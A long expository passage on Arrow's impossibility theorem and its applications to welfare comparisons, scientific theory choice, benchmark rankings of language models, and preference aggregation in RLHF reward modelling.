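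Sen proved that measuring the strength of preferences does not avoid the impossibility unless we can also compare different people's utilities. This is because independence, in this framework, lets the ranking of *x* and *y* depend only on the two numbers each person assigns to them. A change of scale can turn 9 and 5 into any other two numbers with the first one larger, so only their order matters, as in Arrow's original framework.

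The two methods need different kinds of comparison. Adding ten to both of person 2's numbers doesn't affect which sum is larger, so the utilitarian only has to compare gains and losses. It does affect who is worst off, so the Rawlsian has to compare levels. The Rawlsian doesn't have to know the size of any gain, though. If we replace 9 with 6, the four numbers stay in the same order and the Rawlsian still chooses *y*, but the sums become 8 and 9, so the utilitarian switches to *y*.

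Comparable utilities can also solve the problem with the chocolates. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of the number of chocolates they get. The sum of utilities is 10 for (100, 0), about 10.95 for (99, 1), about 14.1 for an equal split, and 10 again for (0, 100). The first transfer is an improvement, but giving person 2 the whole box is not. This rule still treats any two pairs of alternatives alike if people's utilities in them are alike, so it keeps a form of neutrality. It is also still welfarist, so it doesn't address objections based on rights.

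People may also be able to provide comparable information without measuring utility. If voters grade each alternative as good, acceptable or poor, a rule can rank the alternatives by their median grades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that this rule meets Arrow's conditions, restated for grades, when the number of voters is odd and at least three. Arrow mentioned this possibility in a 2012 interview. But the grades have to mean roughly the same thing to everyone. If voters may have very different standards for "good", grades contain no more information than orderings, and a close variant of Arrow's impossibility theorem applies.

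### Dictators who do no harm

Non-dictatorship has received much less criticism than neutrality, perhaps because people are reluctant to defend dictators. But a dictator in Arrow's sense need not have caused the overall ranking to match their preferences.

When only a single profile is considered, a match between one person's ranking and the social ranking is little evidence of dictatorship. Aanund Hylland objected to imposing non-dictatorship in this setting without further thought, because a democratic process can produce such a match when someone happens to win on every issue. When the three bears voted on their porridge, the majority ranking was warm, hot, cold, the same as Baby's. Baby therefore counts as a dictator in that profile, even though each bear had one vote.

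Feldman and Serrano list other innocuous dictators. If everyone has the same preferences and the rule respects unanimity, everyone is a dictator. A person who is indifferent between all the alternatives is also a dictator, since they have no strict preferences for the overall ranking to contradict. If three members of a committee of five have identical preferences, majority voting makes all three of them dictators.

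The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with many profiles, in which Zelig has no preferences of his own and takes on those of whoever is sitting closest to him. He joins a committee of three that decides by majority vote. Whenever Zelig prefers *x* to *y*, so does his neighbour, and their two votes are a majority, so Zelig is a dictator in every profile that can arise. His vote settles the matter when the other two disagree, but the preference it expresses is his neighbour's, so where people sit affects the result more than Zelig does.

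With three alternatives and no ties, there are 216 possible profiles, and 66 of them can arise on Zelig's committee if he may sit next to either colleague. Suppose we add the 30 profiles in which his two colleagues share one ranking and he has another. Majority voting still produces an ordering every time, but Zelig now sometimes loses, so he is no longer a dictator, even though the voting method is the same.

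### When the word has its ordinary meaning

The word "dictator" comes much closer to its ordinary meaning when the person prevails against everyone else, whereas Zelig never prevails against both of his colleagues. An unrestricted domain includes profiles in which the dictator prefers *x* to *y* and everyone else prefers *y* to *x*, and the overall ranking still places *x* above *y*. If only the dictator then changes sides, the overall ranking changes too.

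Pollak's diversity condition guarantees something similar within a single profile. The profile has to include a pair of alternatives on which the dictator disagrees with everyone else, and the dictator wins on that pair too. The condition excludes the committee of five, where the three dictators always have each other's support. Feldman and Serrano make the same point about their own diversity conditions, which rule out a unanimous society and the committee of five. They add that even if one society's dictator is harmless, a dictator may be quite unacceptable in a society with a different profile.

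Even so, a single profile cannot establish that the dictator has any control. Suppose three siblings are dividing an inheritance. Two of them want as much as possible, and the third cares only about how equal the shares are. A judge ranks the possible divisions by how equal they are, without asking the siblings. The judge's ranking is the same as the third sibling's, so the third sibling is a dictator. The ranking also satisfies weak Pareto and neutrality, as does any ranking that matches one person's. To find out whether the third sibling has any power, we would need to know how the judge would rank the divisions in a second profile, where that sibling is as greedy as the others.

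## Criteria in place of voters

Arrow's proof also applies when the orderings come from criteria that each rank the same alternatives, such as cost and safety, instead of from people. If there are at least three alternatives and every combination of rankings is possible, any rule that always produces an ordering and satisfies weak Pareto and independence makes one criterion a dictator. Philosophers have applied this result to the choice between scientific theories, and computer scientists to the ranking of AI models. In both cases it is doubtful whether the criteria's rankings vary as much as the theorem requires.

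### Okasha's argument about scientific theories

Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, an essay from 1977, listed five standard criteria for judging a scientific theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He thought that scientists who accept all five can still rationally choose different theories, because they may give the criteria different weights. On his view there are many acceptable rules for combining the criteria and no neutral way to pick one. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, argued that the problem may be worse, because there may be no acceptable rule at all. His argument has these premises:

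1. *Each criterion gives an ordering of the rival theories.* If a criterion is ambiguous, we can split it. Kuhn thought Copernicus's astronomy simpler than Ptolemy's in its mathematics but no simpler to calculate with, so these can count as two criteria. Scope is harder, because each of two theories may cover things the other does not. Okasha treats a complete ordering as a reasonable idealization.
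2. *Unrestricted domain.* The rule has to work however the criteria rank the theories. Okasha allowed for an exception if, say, greater simplicity always meant less accuracy, but he doubted that such trade-offs always exist.
3. *Weak Pareto.* A theory that is better by every criterion is better overall.
4. *Independence.* The overall ranking of two theories depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
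5. *Non-dictatorship.* No criterion is so important that the theory it favors always wins.

With three or more theories, Arrow's theorem implies that no rule meets all of these conditions.

Okasha considered several ways out. The theorem does not apply to a choice between only two theories, as in most of Kuhn's examples. But climate scientists compare many models, and even a correlation between *x* and *y* has three candidate explanations: *x* causes *y*, *y* causes *x*, or something else causes both. Another option is to let accuracy be the dictator and use simplicity only to break ties, which might appeal to an empiricist. Okasha rejected this because real data contain noise, and the theory that fits the data best may just be fitting the noise. He preferred to give the rule more information than rankings, as Sen had done for social choice.

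### Criteria that cannot change their ranking

In 2015 Morreau objected to the second premise. He argued that if Copernicus's theory is computationally simpler than Ptolemy's, this could not have been otherwise. New observations can change how well the theories fit the data, but not which is simpler. Morreau calls such a criterion rigid. It makes no sense to require a rule to handle profiles that could never arise, so unrestricted domain fails. Morreau concluded that Arrow's theorem does not threaten theory choice.

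Tycho Brahe's theory, in which the other planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth, is a third candidate. With three theories and two criteria, there are 169 possible profiles, but at most 13 remain if simplicity can order the theories in only one way.

Okasha's reply, also from 2015, begins with doubts about rigidity. The philosopher David Hull held that a theory's identity is determined by its historical descent, so Copernicus's theory could have developed quite differently and remained the same theory. Okasha did not know whether it could have changed enough to reverse the ranking by simplicity. He also noted that some philosophers think judgments of simplicity depend partly on background assumptions about the world. But he largely shared Morreau's intuition, and he conceded that unrestricted domain is the wrong condition for theory choice. He had overlooked that every profile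 has to describe the same theories.

Okasha did not concede that restricting the domain removes the threat, because many smaller domains also force a dictator. Apart from Weymark's result for criteria without ties, he knew of no proof either way for a domain in which the ordering by simplicity is fixed, and he said that Morreau had not supplied one. Morreau had called the matter an open question in a footnote, which Okasha thought hard to reconcile with Morreau's claim to have vindicated Kuhn.

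Okasha added that rigidity does not affect his Bayesian version of the problem. Its two criteria are a theory's prior probability (how probable the theory is before the evidence) and its likelihood (how probable the theory makes the evidence). People could assign different priors, and different evidence would give different likelihoods, so neither criterion's ordering of theories is fixed.

### Who was right

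Okasha was right about the logic, but the answer to the open question favors Morreau. Suppose Copernicus's theory is the simplest of the three and Ptolemy's the least simple. A rule can then put Ptolemy's theory last in every case and rank the other two by accuracy. This rule mirrors the earlier one, which always puts *a* first and ranks *b* and *c* as person 2 does, and it meets Arrow's other conditions for the same reasons.

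This also works for any larger number of theories, and it works with ties unless simplicity ranks all the theories equally. If only the last theory differs from the rest in simplicity, the rule should instead put one of the others first and rank everything else by accuracy. *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* likewise reports, citing a 2019 paper by Nguyen, that Arrow's other conditions have been proved compatible on Morreau's domain.

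But no astronomer should use this rule, because it would put Ptolemy's theory last even if every observation supported it. Arrow's conditions are compatible here only because independence lets a rule treat one pair of theories differently from another.

If we also require neutrality, the impossibility returns, even though the ranking by simplicity is fixed. If the three theories differ in simplicity, the domain contains every pattern without ties, as does the earlier domain in which person 1 always has *abc*. A neutral rule that satisfies weak Pareto must therefore follow the same criterion whenever the criteria disagree.

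Kuhn's idea of weighting the criteria leaves little choice if two scientists use only rankings by simplicity and accuracy and treat like cases alike, because each must then give one criterion complete priority over the other. Morreau accepts that theorems of this kind constrain theory choice to some extent, at least in Toy Science. Whether they constrain actual sciences depends on whether the rival theories in a field could have been ranked in so many different orders by their fit to the data, which nobody in this debate has shown.

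### Numbers and grades

Okasha's Bayesian example avoids the problem by using numbers. The rule multiplies each theory's prior probability by its likelihood and ranks the theories by the result:

| | Prior | Likelihood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Theory 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |

Theory 2 ranks higher. If its likelihood were only 0.15, its product would be 0.045 and theory 1 would rank higher, although each criterion would still order the two theories the same way. So the rule applies one formula to every pair of theories without giving either criterion complete priority.

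In a reply to Okasha with the same main title, *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, Stegenga (2015) doubted that scientists often have such numbers. We can count the free parameters in a statistical model to measure its simplicity. But when biologists in the 1940s debated whether genes were made of protein or DNA, neither theory had any parameters to count. We may be able to say that Lavoisier's chemistry was more fruitful than Priestley's, but not by how much. Stegenga concluded that Arrow's result still applies to most of science, and that avoiding it would require a common scale for the criteria.

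Okasha agreed that numbers are often unavailable but denied that a common scale is necessary. Comparing percentage changes can be enough. In the table, going from theory 1 to theory 2 halves the prior and triples the likelihood, whatever units we use for either.

Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, proposes something between rankings and numbers. A scientist grades each theory on each criterion, using a scale such as excellent, very good, good, fair and poor. He suggests these grades for an astronomer around 1600:

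| | Ptolemy | Copernicus |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Good | Good |
| Consistency with accepted physics | Good | Bad |
| Simplicity | Fair | Very good |

His rule, Majority Judgment, ranks theories by their median grade. Both theories have a median of "good", so the grades on either side break the tie. Ptolemy's are closer together, which counts as greater agreement among the criteria, so his theory wins. If simplicity counts double, Copernicus wins. This makes Kuhn's thesis precise, since two scientists can agree on every grade and on the rule but choose different theories because they weight the criteria differently.

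Boyer-Kassem adapts results that Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proved for elections. Infinitely many rules for combining grades always produce an ordering, treat theories alike, and never change the order of two theories when a third appears. Majority Judgment is the only one of these that also limits the effect of mistaken or exaggerated grades in cases where the higher a criterion grades one theory, the lower it grades the other.

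Boyer-Kassem also assumes that any combination of grades is possible, so Morreau's objection might seem to apply again. He replies that scientists need one rule for many different sets of theories, and the grades vary from set to set even if they are fixed within each. This is much closer to richness than to Arrow's unrestricted domain, because the variety comes from different alternatives. He also points out that losing the assumption would damage his argument less than Okasha's. Okasha needed unrestricted domain to prove an impossibility, but without it Majority Judgment would still be a suitable rule, though it could not be proved to be the only one.

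As with voters' grades, the grades need a shared meaning across criteria, so that "good" accuracy is worth as much as "good" simplicity. The proposal also leaves open which medians to take first when several scientists grade the theories. In Boyer-Kassem's example with three scientists and three criteria, one theory wins if we first take each scientist's median, and the other wins if we first take the median for each criterion.

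Scientists who weight the criteria differently can still choose the same theory. *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* argues that Newton's physics was better than its Cartesian rival by every criterion, so scientists could agree on it whatever their weights. In such cases, weak Pareto is enough to choose between the theories.

### A cycle among language models

Benchmarks that measure several things at once raise the same problem for ranking AI models. In 2024 Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt used Arrow's theorem to analyse benchmarks made up of many tasks, and found a trade-off between how diverse the tasks are and how stable the ranking is. In *Beyond Arrow* (2026), Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues respond by asking when a good ranking is possible. They treat metrics, such as accuracy and speed, as the voters and AI models as the alternatives.

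Most of their data come from HELM, a framework that evaluates language models on many metrics, and specifically from its results on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. The 23 models are by now old ones, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. Each subject gives one profile, because a model's scores differ from subject to subject. Here are the scores of three models in formal logic:

| Metric | Best | Second | Third |
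|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.40) |
| Time in seconds | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (0.49) |
| Length of output in bytes | GPT-3.5 (1.00) | GPT-4 (1.17) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

The rankings of the three models by accuracy, time and length follow the same pattern as Condorcet's three rankings. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length.

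Gordienko and colleagues found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. This figure exaggerates the problem because a subject counts if any three of the 22 models form a cycle on any three of six metrics, which makes 30,800 combinations to search in each subject. Their test of accuracy, time and length on 83 sets of models is a better guide to how often majority rule fails. In that test, majority rule gave a transitive ranking in 3,825 of 4,731 cases, or 81 percent.

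Ranking models by their average place across the metrics avoids cycles. This method, the Borda count, gives the same order as "mean win rate", which many benchmarks use. But the order of two models can depend on which others are in the comparison. In high school world history, Claude 3 Opus was third among the 15 most accurate models. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all of them, moved Claude to fifth, below Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude's place on time but not GPT-3.5's. Adding a model reversed the order of some pair in 44 of the 57 subjects. These reversals do not strictly violate Arrow's independence condition, which keeps the alternatives the same, but they have the same cause as a violation, which is that the rule uses the positions of other models to rank two of them.

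### Three restrictions on the metrics

Gordienko and colleagues test three properties of a profile, each of which guarantees that majority rule gives an ordering (for the first two, if the number of metrics is odd):

- *Single-peakedness*: the models fit on one line along which each metric has a single best point.
- *Group separability*: any set of three or more models splits into two groups such that every metric ranks one group entirely above the other, though metrics may differ about which group is on top.
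- *Distance restriction*: any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

The paper's example of single-peakedness, which uses questions about human aging, has the same pattern as the three bears' porridge. Accuracy and time rank GPT-3.5 and two versions of GPT-4 in opposite orders, with the older GPT-4 in the middle both times. Length ranks the older GPT-4 first, so it beats each of the others by two metrics to one.

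The researchers combined the 83 sets of three to nine models with 42 sets of metrics, making 3,486 settings, each with 57 subjects. The metrics are four measures of accuracy, which differ only in how strictly they match a model's answer to the correct one, and two measures of efficiency, time and length. The rankings were single-peaked in every subject in 1,426 settings, or 41 percent. Group separability held in every subject in 1,208 settings, and the distance restriction did in 461.

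These counts depend on how ties are broken, since the tests need strict rankings. The figure of 1,426 comes from putting tied models in alphabetical order. Reverse alphabetical order gives 1,342, and only 1,208 settings pass both ways. Random tie-breaking gives an average of 30 percent over ten repetitions, or about 1,058 settings. The share of individual profiles that are single-peaked hardly changes, at 69 percent with alphabetical order and 70 percent with random tie-breaking. Random tie-breaking probably lowers the count for whole settings because ties can be broken differently in each subject, and a setting is disqualified if it fails in any of the 57 subjects.

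### Comparison with random rankings

If each metric ranked the models at random, only 35 percent of the profiles would be single-peaked, compared with the 69 percent observed. Majority rule would give an ordering for 67 percent of them, compared with 94 percent. Gordienko and colleagues conclude that real benchmarks have structure that random rankings lack. But much of that structure comes from counting accuracy several times, as their results for sets of three metrics suggest:

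| Metrics | Single-peaked profiles | Majority rule gives an ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Three of accuracy | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 82.39% | 99.94% |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 39.79% | 80.84% |

The second row's 99.94 percent is unimpressive because two nearly identical measures of accuracy will almost always outvote one measure of efficiency, so the overall ranking is mostly the ranking by accuracy. The third row is a better test because its metrics measure different things. For the same sets of models, random rankings by three metrics would be single-peaked 46 percent of the time, compared with the 40 percent observed. A rough calculation suggests that they would also give a transitive majority in about 80 to 83 percent of cases, much the same as on HELM. So when the metrics differ, there is little sign that their rankings are more compatible than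 random ones.

Results from two other collections of benchmarks, which compare simpler machine-learning methods, are weaker still. On PMLB, 7 of 63 datasets were single-peaked. On OpenML, where the criteria are accuracy, training time and test time, none of the 80 datasets were single-peaked and only four were group-separable. Majority rule still gave an ordering on 51 of the PMLB datasets and 40 of the OpenML ones, since the three properties are sufficient for an ordering but not necessary.

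Gordienko and colleagues recommend testing for the three properties first and checking majority rule directly if they fail. If majority rule does not give an ordering, a benchmark can still name the model that beats every other, if there is one, or publish a shortlist. Such a model existed on 21 of the 40 OpenML datasets without an ordering. Once the scores are available, though, it is simpler to skip the properties and check for a cycle directly. The properties would be more useful if they let us predict that future models and subjects will not produce a cycle, but the results above give little reason to predict that unless the metrics are nearly duplicates.

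Even with perfect structure within each subject, the researchers still have to combine 57 rankings into one. They choose the most central of the 57, much as one might choose a median. The subjects are now the voters, so this is the kind of problem that Zhang and Hardt studied. The three properties do not measure how much the subjects disagree with each other.

### Whether a leaderboard has to be neutral

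Gordienko and colleagues do not test whether their domain is rich. It probably isn't when all the metrics measure accuracy, because two nearly identical metrics will rarely, if ever, rank three models in opposite orders. It may well be rich when the metrics are accuracy, time and length. Three metrics can rank three placeholders in 216 ways without ties, and 22 models can fill those placeholders in 9,240 ways in each subject. If the domain is rich, Morreau's theorem leaves few options for a rule that uses only rankings. Majority rule is neutral and has no dictator, so it must sometimes produce a cycle. Ranking by average place always gives an ordering, but it can settle the same kind of disagreement differently for different pairs.

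A leaderboard should not favor particular models, which seems a good reason to want neutrality. But neutrality in the sense of the theorem requires more than impartiality, because it also forbids a rule to consider how far apart two models are. Suppose we score the three models in formal logic by subtracting the time in seconds from the accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy | Time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
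| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | −0.01 |

GPT-4 is more accurate and slower than both Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. The formula ranks it below Qwen1.5, which is much faster, but above GPT-3.5, which is only a little faster and far less accurate. In both comparisons, GPT-4 ranks higher on accuracy and lower on speed, so the formula violates neutrality, even though it treats every model alike. The formula always gives an ordering, neither metric is a dictator, and adding another model cannot change the order of these three.

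The formula also counts one second as much as 100 percentage points of accuracy. If we measure time in minutes instead, GPT-4 comes first. Anyone who uses such a formula to avoid Arrow's theorem therefore has to decide how much accuracy a second is worth, which can't be worked out from the rankings.

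## Combining many people's preferences in AI alignment

Chatbot developers routinely combine people's preferences during training. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators choose the better of two responses to a prompt. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses without moving too far from its earlier behavior. The reward model gives each response a single score even when annotators disagree, so *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) treats reward modelling as a way of aggregating preferences.

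### From comparisons to scores

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

> probability that an annotator prefers *a* to *b* = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of *a* − score of *b*))

Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of two points gives 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

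In Arrow's terms, the annotators are the people, the responses to a prompt are the alternatives, the order of the reward model's scores is the overall ranking, and the training procedure is the aggregation rule. The match is imperfect because Arrow's rule starts from complete orderings, while an annotator compares only a few pairs. The reward model also has to score new responses to new prompts, for people who gave no feedback. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) discusses how such differences affect what the classical theorems mean for RLHF.

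### The Borda result

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this procedure ranks responses by their Borda count. They assumed unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each response any score.

When the scores fit best, no small change to one response's score can improve the fit, so the share of comparisons the formula predicts the response will win must equal the share it actually wins. The predicted share rises with the score, so responses that win more often have higher scores. The number of comparisons a response wins is its Borda count, if each annotator's ranking gives it one point for each response below it.

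Here is an example with ten annotators and three responses. The last three rows give the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores, with *c* set to zero because only differences matter:

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Five annotators | *bac* | *bac* |
| Four annotators | *acb* | *abc* |
| One annotator | *cba* | *cba* |
| Comparisons *a* wins | 4 + 9 = 13 | 4 + 9 = 13 |
| Comparisons *b* wins | 6 + 5 = 11 | 6 + 9 = 15 |
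| Comparisons *c* wins | 1 + 5 = 6 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Score of *a* | 0.99 | 2.04 |
| Score of *b* | 0.71 | 2.38 |
| Score of *c* | 0 | 0 |

The same six annotators prefer *b* to *a* in both cases, but *a* scores higher in the first case and *b* in the second. The order changes only because four annotators moved *c* below *b*, which violates independence.

Under the same idealized assumptions, the procedure meets Arrow's other conditions. Scores are numbers, so they always give an ordering. The procedure accepts any combination of rankings if it includes the small penalty on extreme scores that Siththaranjan and colleagues add to ensure that a best fit exists. If everyone prefers *x* to *y*, then *x* wins more comparisons, so weak Pareto holds. Nobody is a dictator, because everyone's choices count equally. Arrow's theorem implies that a rule with these four properties must violate independence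 in some cases.

Some developers replace the annotators' choices about each pair with the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues note that training then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, a method known as the Copeland rule. This rule also violates independence. With Condorcet's rankings *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, each response wins one contest, so all three tie. If the third person switches from *cab* to *abc*, *a* wins two contests and *b* wins one, so *a* now ranks above *b* even though nobody has changed their mind about those two.

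The choice of which responses to compare can also affect the result. In the first case above, *b* would beat *a* by six to four if the developer had not generated *c*. Language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and each paraphrase counts as a separate alternative. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many near-copies, but it requires the developer to decide which responses are similar.

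Comparisons also don't show how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and could mention Pell Grants, which are federal aid for low-income students. If most users have high incomes, most will prefer a response that leaves the grants out, though this helps them only a little and may hurt the others a great deal. The Borda count then ranks that response higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

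### When the reward model uses features

A real reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters, so the scores cannot be set independently. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study a simple version of this restriction in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. Each response has a list of numerical features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. Each annotator's preferences also come from a weighted sum of these features, but with that annotator's own weights.

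Ge and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training can then violate weak Pareto. In their example there are two features. One group of annotators values both equally, and a smaller group wants as little as possible of the first. The numbers for the near-copy of *c* and the group sizes here are one way to fill in the details:

| Response | Features | Value to two thirds of annotators | Value to one third | Learned reward, roughly |
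|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 2 and 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| *b* | 1 and 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.47 |
| *c* | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Near-copy of *c* | −0.01 and 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | just below 0 |

The two groups rank *a*, *b* and *c* in opposite orders, so the best fit spaces the three scores evenly. The only weighted sums that do this ignore the second feature. If we add a near-copy of each response, the best fit hardly changes. Everyone prefers the near-copy of *c* to *c*, but the near-copy has less of the first feature, so it gets a lower reward.

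Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that weak Pareto can fail even with more flexible reward models, such as polynomials of any fixed degree or small neural networks. They also show that it holds for weighted sums of features in an idealized setting where the comparisons cover all directions in feature space equally. Unanimity is rare among many annotators, so the failure matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A response can then score higher than another that is better on every principle.

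Ge and colleagues propose a different rule, which fills the ranking from the top. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that each place goes to the response with the most majority wins among those that some weighted sum could put there, and that no response may rank above one that everyone prefers to it. The rule therefore satisfies weak Pareto. It also returns the majority ranking whenever one exists and a weighted sum can produce it.

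*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) instead allows a separate correction to each response's score. Suppose three responses *a*, *b* and *c* have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A weighted sum can rank them only *abc* or *cba*, but adding 1.001 to the score of *b* gives the ranking *bca*. The method finds the smallest corrections that respect unanimous preferences and as many majority preferences as its treatment of cycles allows. These corrections don't help score new responses, so a second version also penalizes the weighted sum for each comparison it gets wrong. On a dataset with separate labels from each annotator, this version's weighted sum violated unanimous and majority preferences 16 percent less often than Bradley–Terry training did.

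### One prompt with fixed responses

Arrow's framework applies directly to a single prompt with a fixed set of responses. Whether the impossibility result follows depends on which profiles of rankings the annotators could have. They could probably rank responses to a request for an opinion on abortion in many different ways, but there may be very little variety in how they could rank answers to a simple addition problem.

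Ge and colleagues' restriction on preferences excludes most rankings, but it does not avoid the impossibility if each annotator may have any weights. For ten responses with two features each, no three of them on a line, weighted sums can produce at most 90 of the 3,628,800 rankings without ties. Hollender and Kraiczy note that a weighted sum can produce any reward differences among three responses that do not lie on a line, so every triple is free. By the version of Arrow's theorem for free triples, any rule that satisfies weak Pareto and independence and always gives an ordering has a dictator. This is an inference from the theorem, but it agrees with the earlier result for people who maximise expected utility, which is also a weighted sum. Majority rule does work on the 512 single-peaked rankings of ten alternatives, even though they outnumber these 90.

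Under the stronger assumption that there are only two features and everyone wants more of both, a rule can avoid Arrow's impossibility by following the annotator whose trade-off between them is in the middle, as with two public goods. This generally doesn't work with a third feature.

### All prompts and responses at once

We could instead treat every possible response to every possible prompt as one set of alternatives, with people's actual preferences as the single profile. The relevant theorems are then those for a fixed profile, which assume neutrality and enough variety within the profile.

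The number of alternatives is hardly a problem for Pollak's condition. Suppose a language model's response contains 100 tokens (pieces of text) from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ such responses, most of them gibberish, which is enough to meet the counting bound for up to 1,265 people. For a million people, the responses would have to be about 79,000 tokens long. But meeting the bound does not guarantee that the condition holds, and nobody has shown that the responses fit every possible pattern of disagreement.

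These theorems don't apply to Bradley–Terry training in any case, because it isn't neutral. Suppose the two columns in the example with ten annotators are their rankings for two different prompts. On both prompts, the same six people prefer *b* to *a* and the same four prefer *a* to *b*. Yet the procedure ranks *a* above *b* on the first prompt and *b* above *a* on the second.

This setup also requires more than a developer needs. A ranking of all the alternatives would have to compare a good poem with a good answer about taxes, but a chatbot only has to choose among responses to the prompt it receives.

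### The same procedure on new prompts

In practice, developers apply one procedure to many prompts, each with its own responses. Morreau's theorem is closer to this situation than Arrow's, because Morreau's proof still works when the sets of three alternatives belong to different prompts. This extension to prompts is an inference. It requires that, for each pattern of rankings, some prompt has three responses that people rank in that pattern. The procedure must also resolve the same pattern of disagreement the same way on every prompt.

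The first requirement is plausible when there are few voters. If the voters are two principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, we only need to find sets of responses that cover every combination of the two rankings. A rule that uses only these rankings, always gives an ordering, and satisfies weak Pareto and neutrality must then give one principle complete priority. With thousands of annotators, the responses are much less likely to cover every combination of rankings.

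An experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows what can happen when training mixes two principles without giving either one priority. They trained reward models on comparisons in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response:

| Training data | How often the harmful response scores higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
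|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

For the last row, the reward model estimated a range of scores for each response, and the researchers used a value near the bottom of that range. Responses that are very good by one principle and very bad by the other have a wide range, so they score poorly. A single score would not show this disagreement.

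Whether a procedure should be neutral across prompts depends on how similar the prompts are. Six annotators out of ten might reasonably decide the style of a poem but not the dose of a medicine. Among similar prompts, though, it is hard to justify siding with the majority on one and the minority on another just because the developer generated a different third response.

### Cycles in preference data

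No set of scores can agree with all the majorities in a Condorcet cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences whenever there is no cycle. If equal numbers of annotators hold Condorcet's three rankings, each response wins half of its comparisons, so Bradley–Terry training gives all three the same score. The reward model then predicts an even split on every pair, although the annotators split two to one. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes that more elaborate reward models have the same limitation if their final output is a single score.

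Liu and colleagues also prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows, as long as there are at least three annotators and their rankings follow a certain random model. In the simplest case, where every ranking is equally likely, three annotators produce a cycle on any given three responses with probability 12/216, or one in 18. Ten responses contain 120 sets of three, so they produce between six and seven cycles on average. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that the probability of a cycle approaches one as the number of annotators grows, but the theorem is about the number of responses.

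This is weaker evidence about real annotators than it may seem. In the theorem, a single cycle anywhere among the responses counts, even if it involves only bad ones, and real preferences are not random in this way. To measure how often cycles occur, we would need several people to compare the same sets of responses. We cannot tell what the majority prefers from a dataset with one label per pair, so it remains unclear how often majority cycles occur among annotators.

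*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that a small language model, Llama 3 8B, made inconsistent judgments of this kind 10.8 percent of the time when it compared responses, but that rate describes one AI evaluator rather than a majority of people. The cycles that Gordienko and colleagues found in benchmark results were also among metrics rather than people.

### Rules that produce lotteries

A chatbot only needs a way to choose one response, possibly at random, not a ranking of all possible responses. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the responses so that, on average, no other lottery beats it in a majority comparison. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues that this rule is well suited to language models.

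Suppose 55 percent of annotators prefer *a* to *b*, 60 percent prefer *b* to *c*, and 65 percent prefer *c* to *a*. The maximal lottery chooses *a* with probability 1/3, *b* with probability 1/2 and *c* with probability 1/6. Against *a*, for example, the lottery picks *b* half of the time and loses by 10 points, and picks *c* a sixth of the time and wins by 30 points, so it breaks even on average. It also breaks even against *b* and *c*.

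This rule avoids Arrow's theorem by not requiring an overall ordering. Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to language models. It trains a model to produce responses that annotators prefer to those of any competing model.

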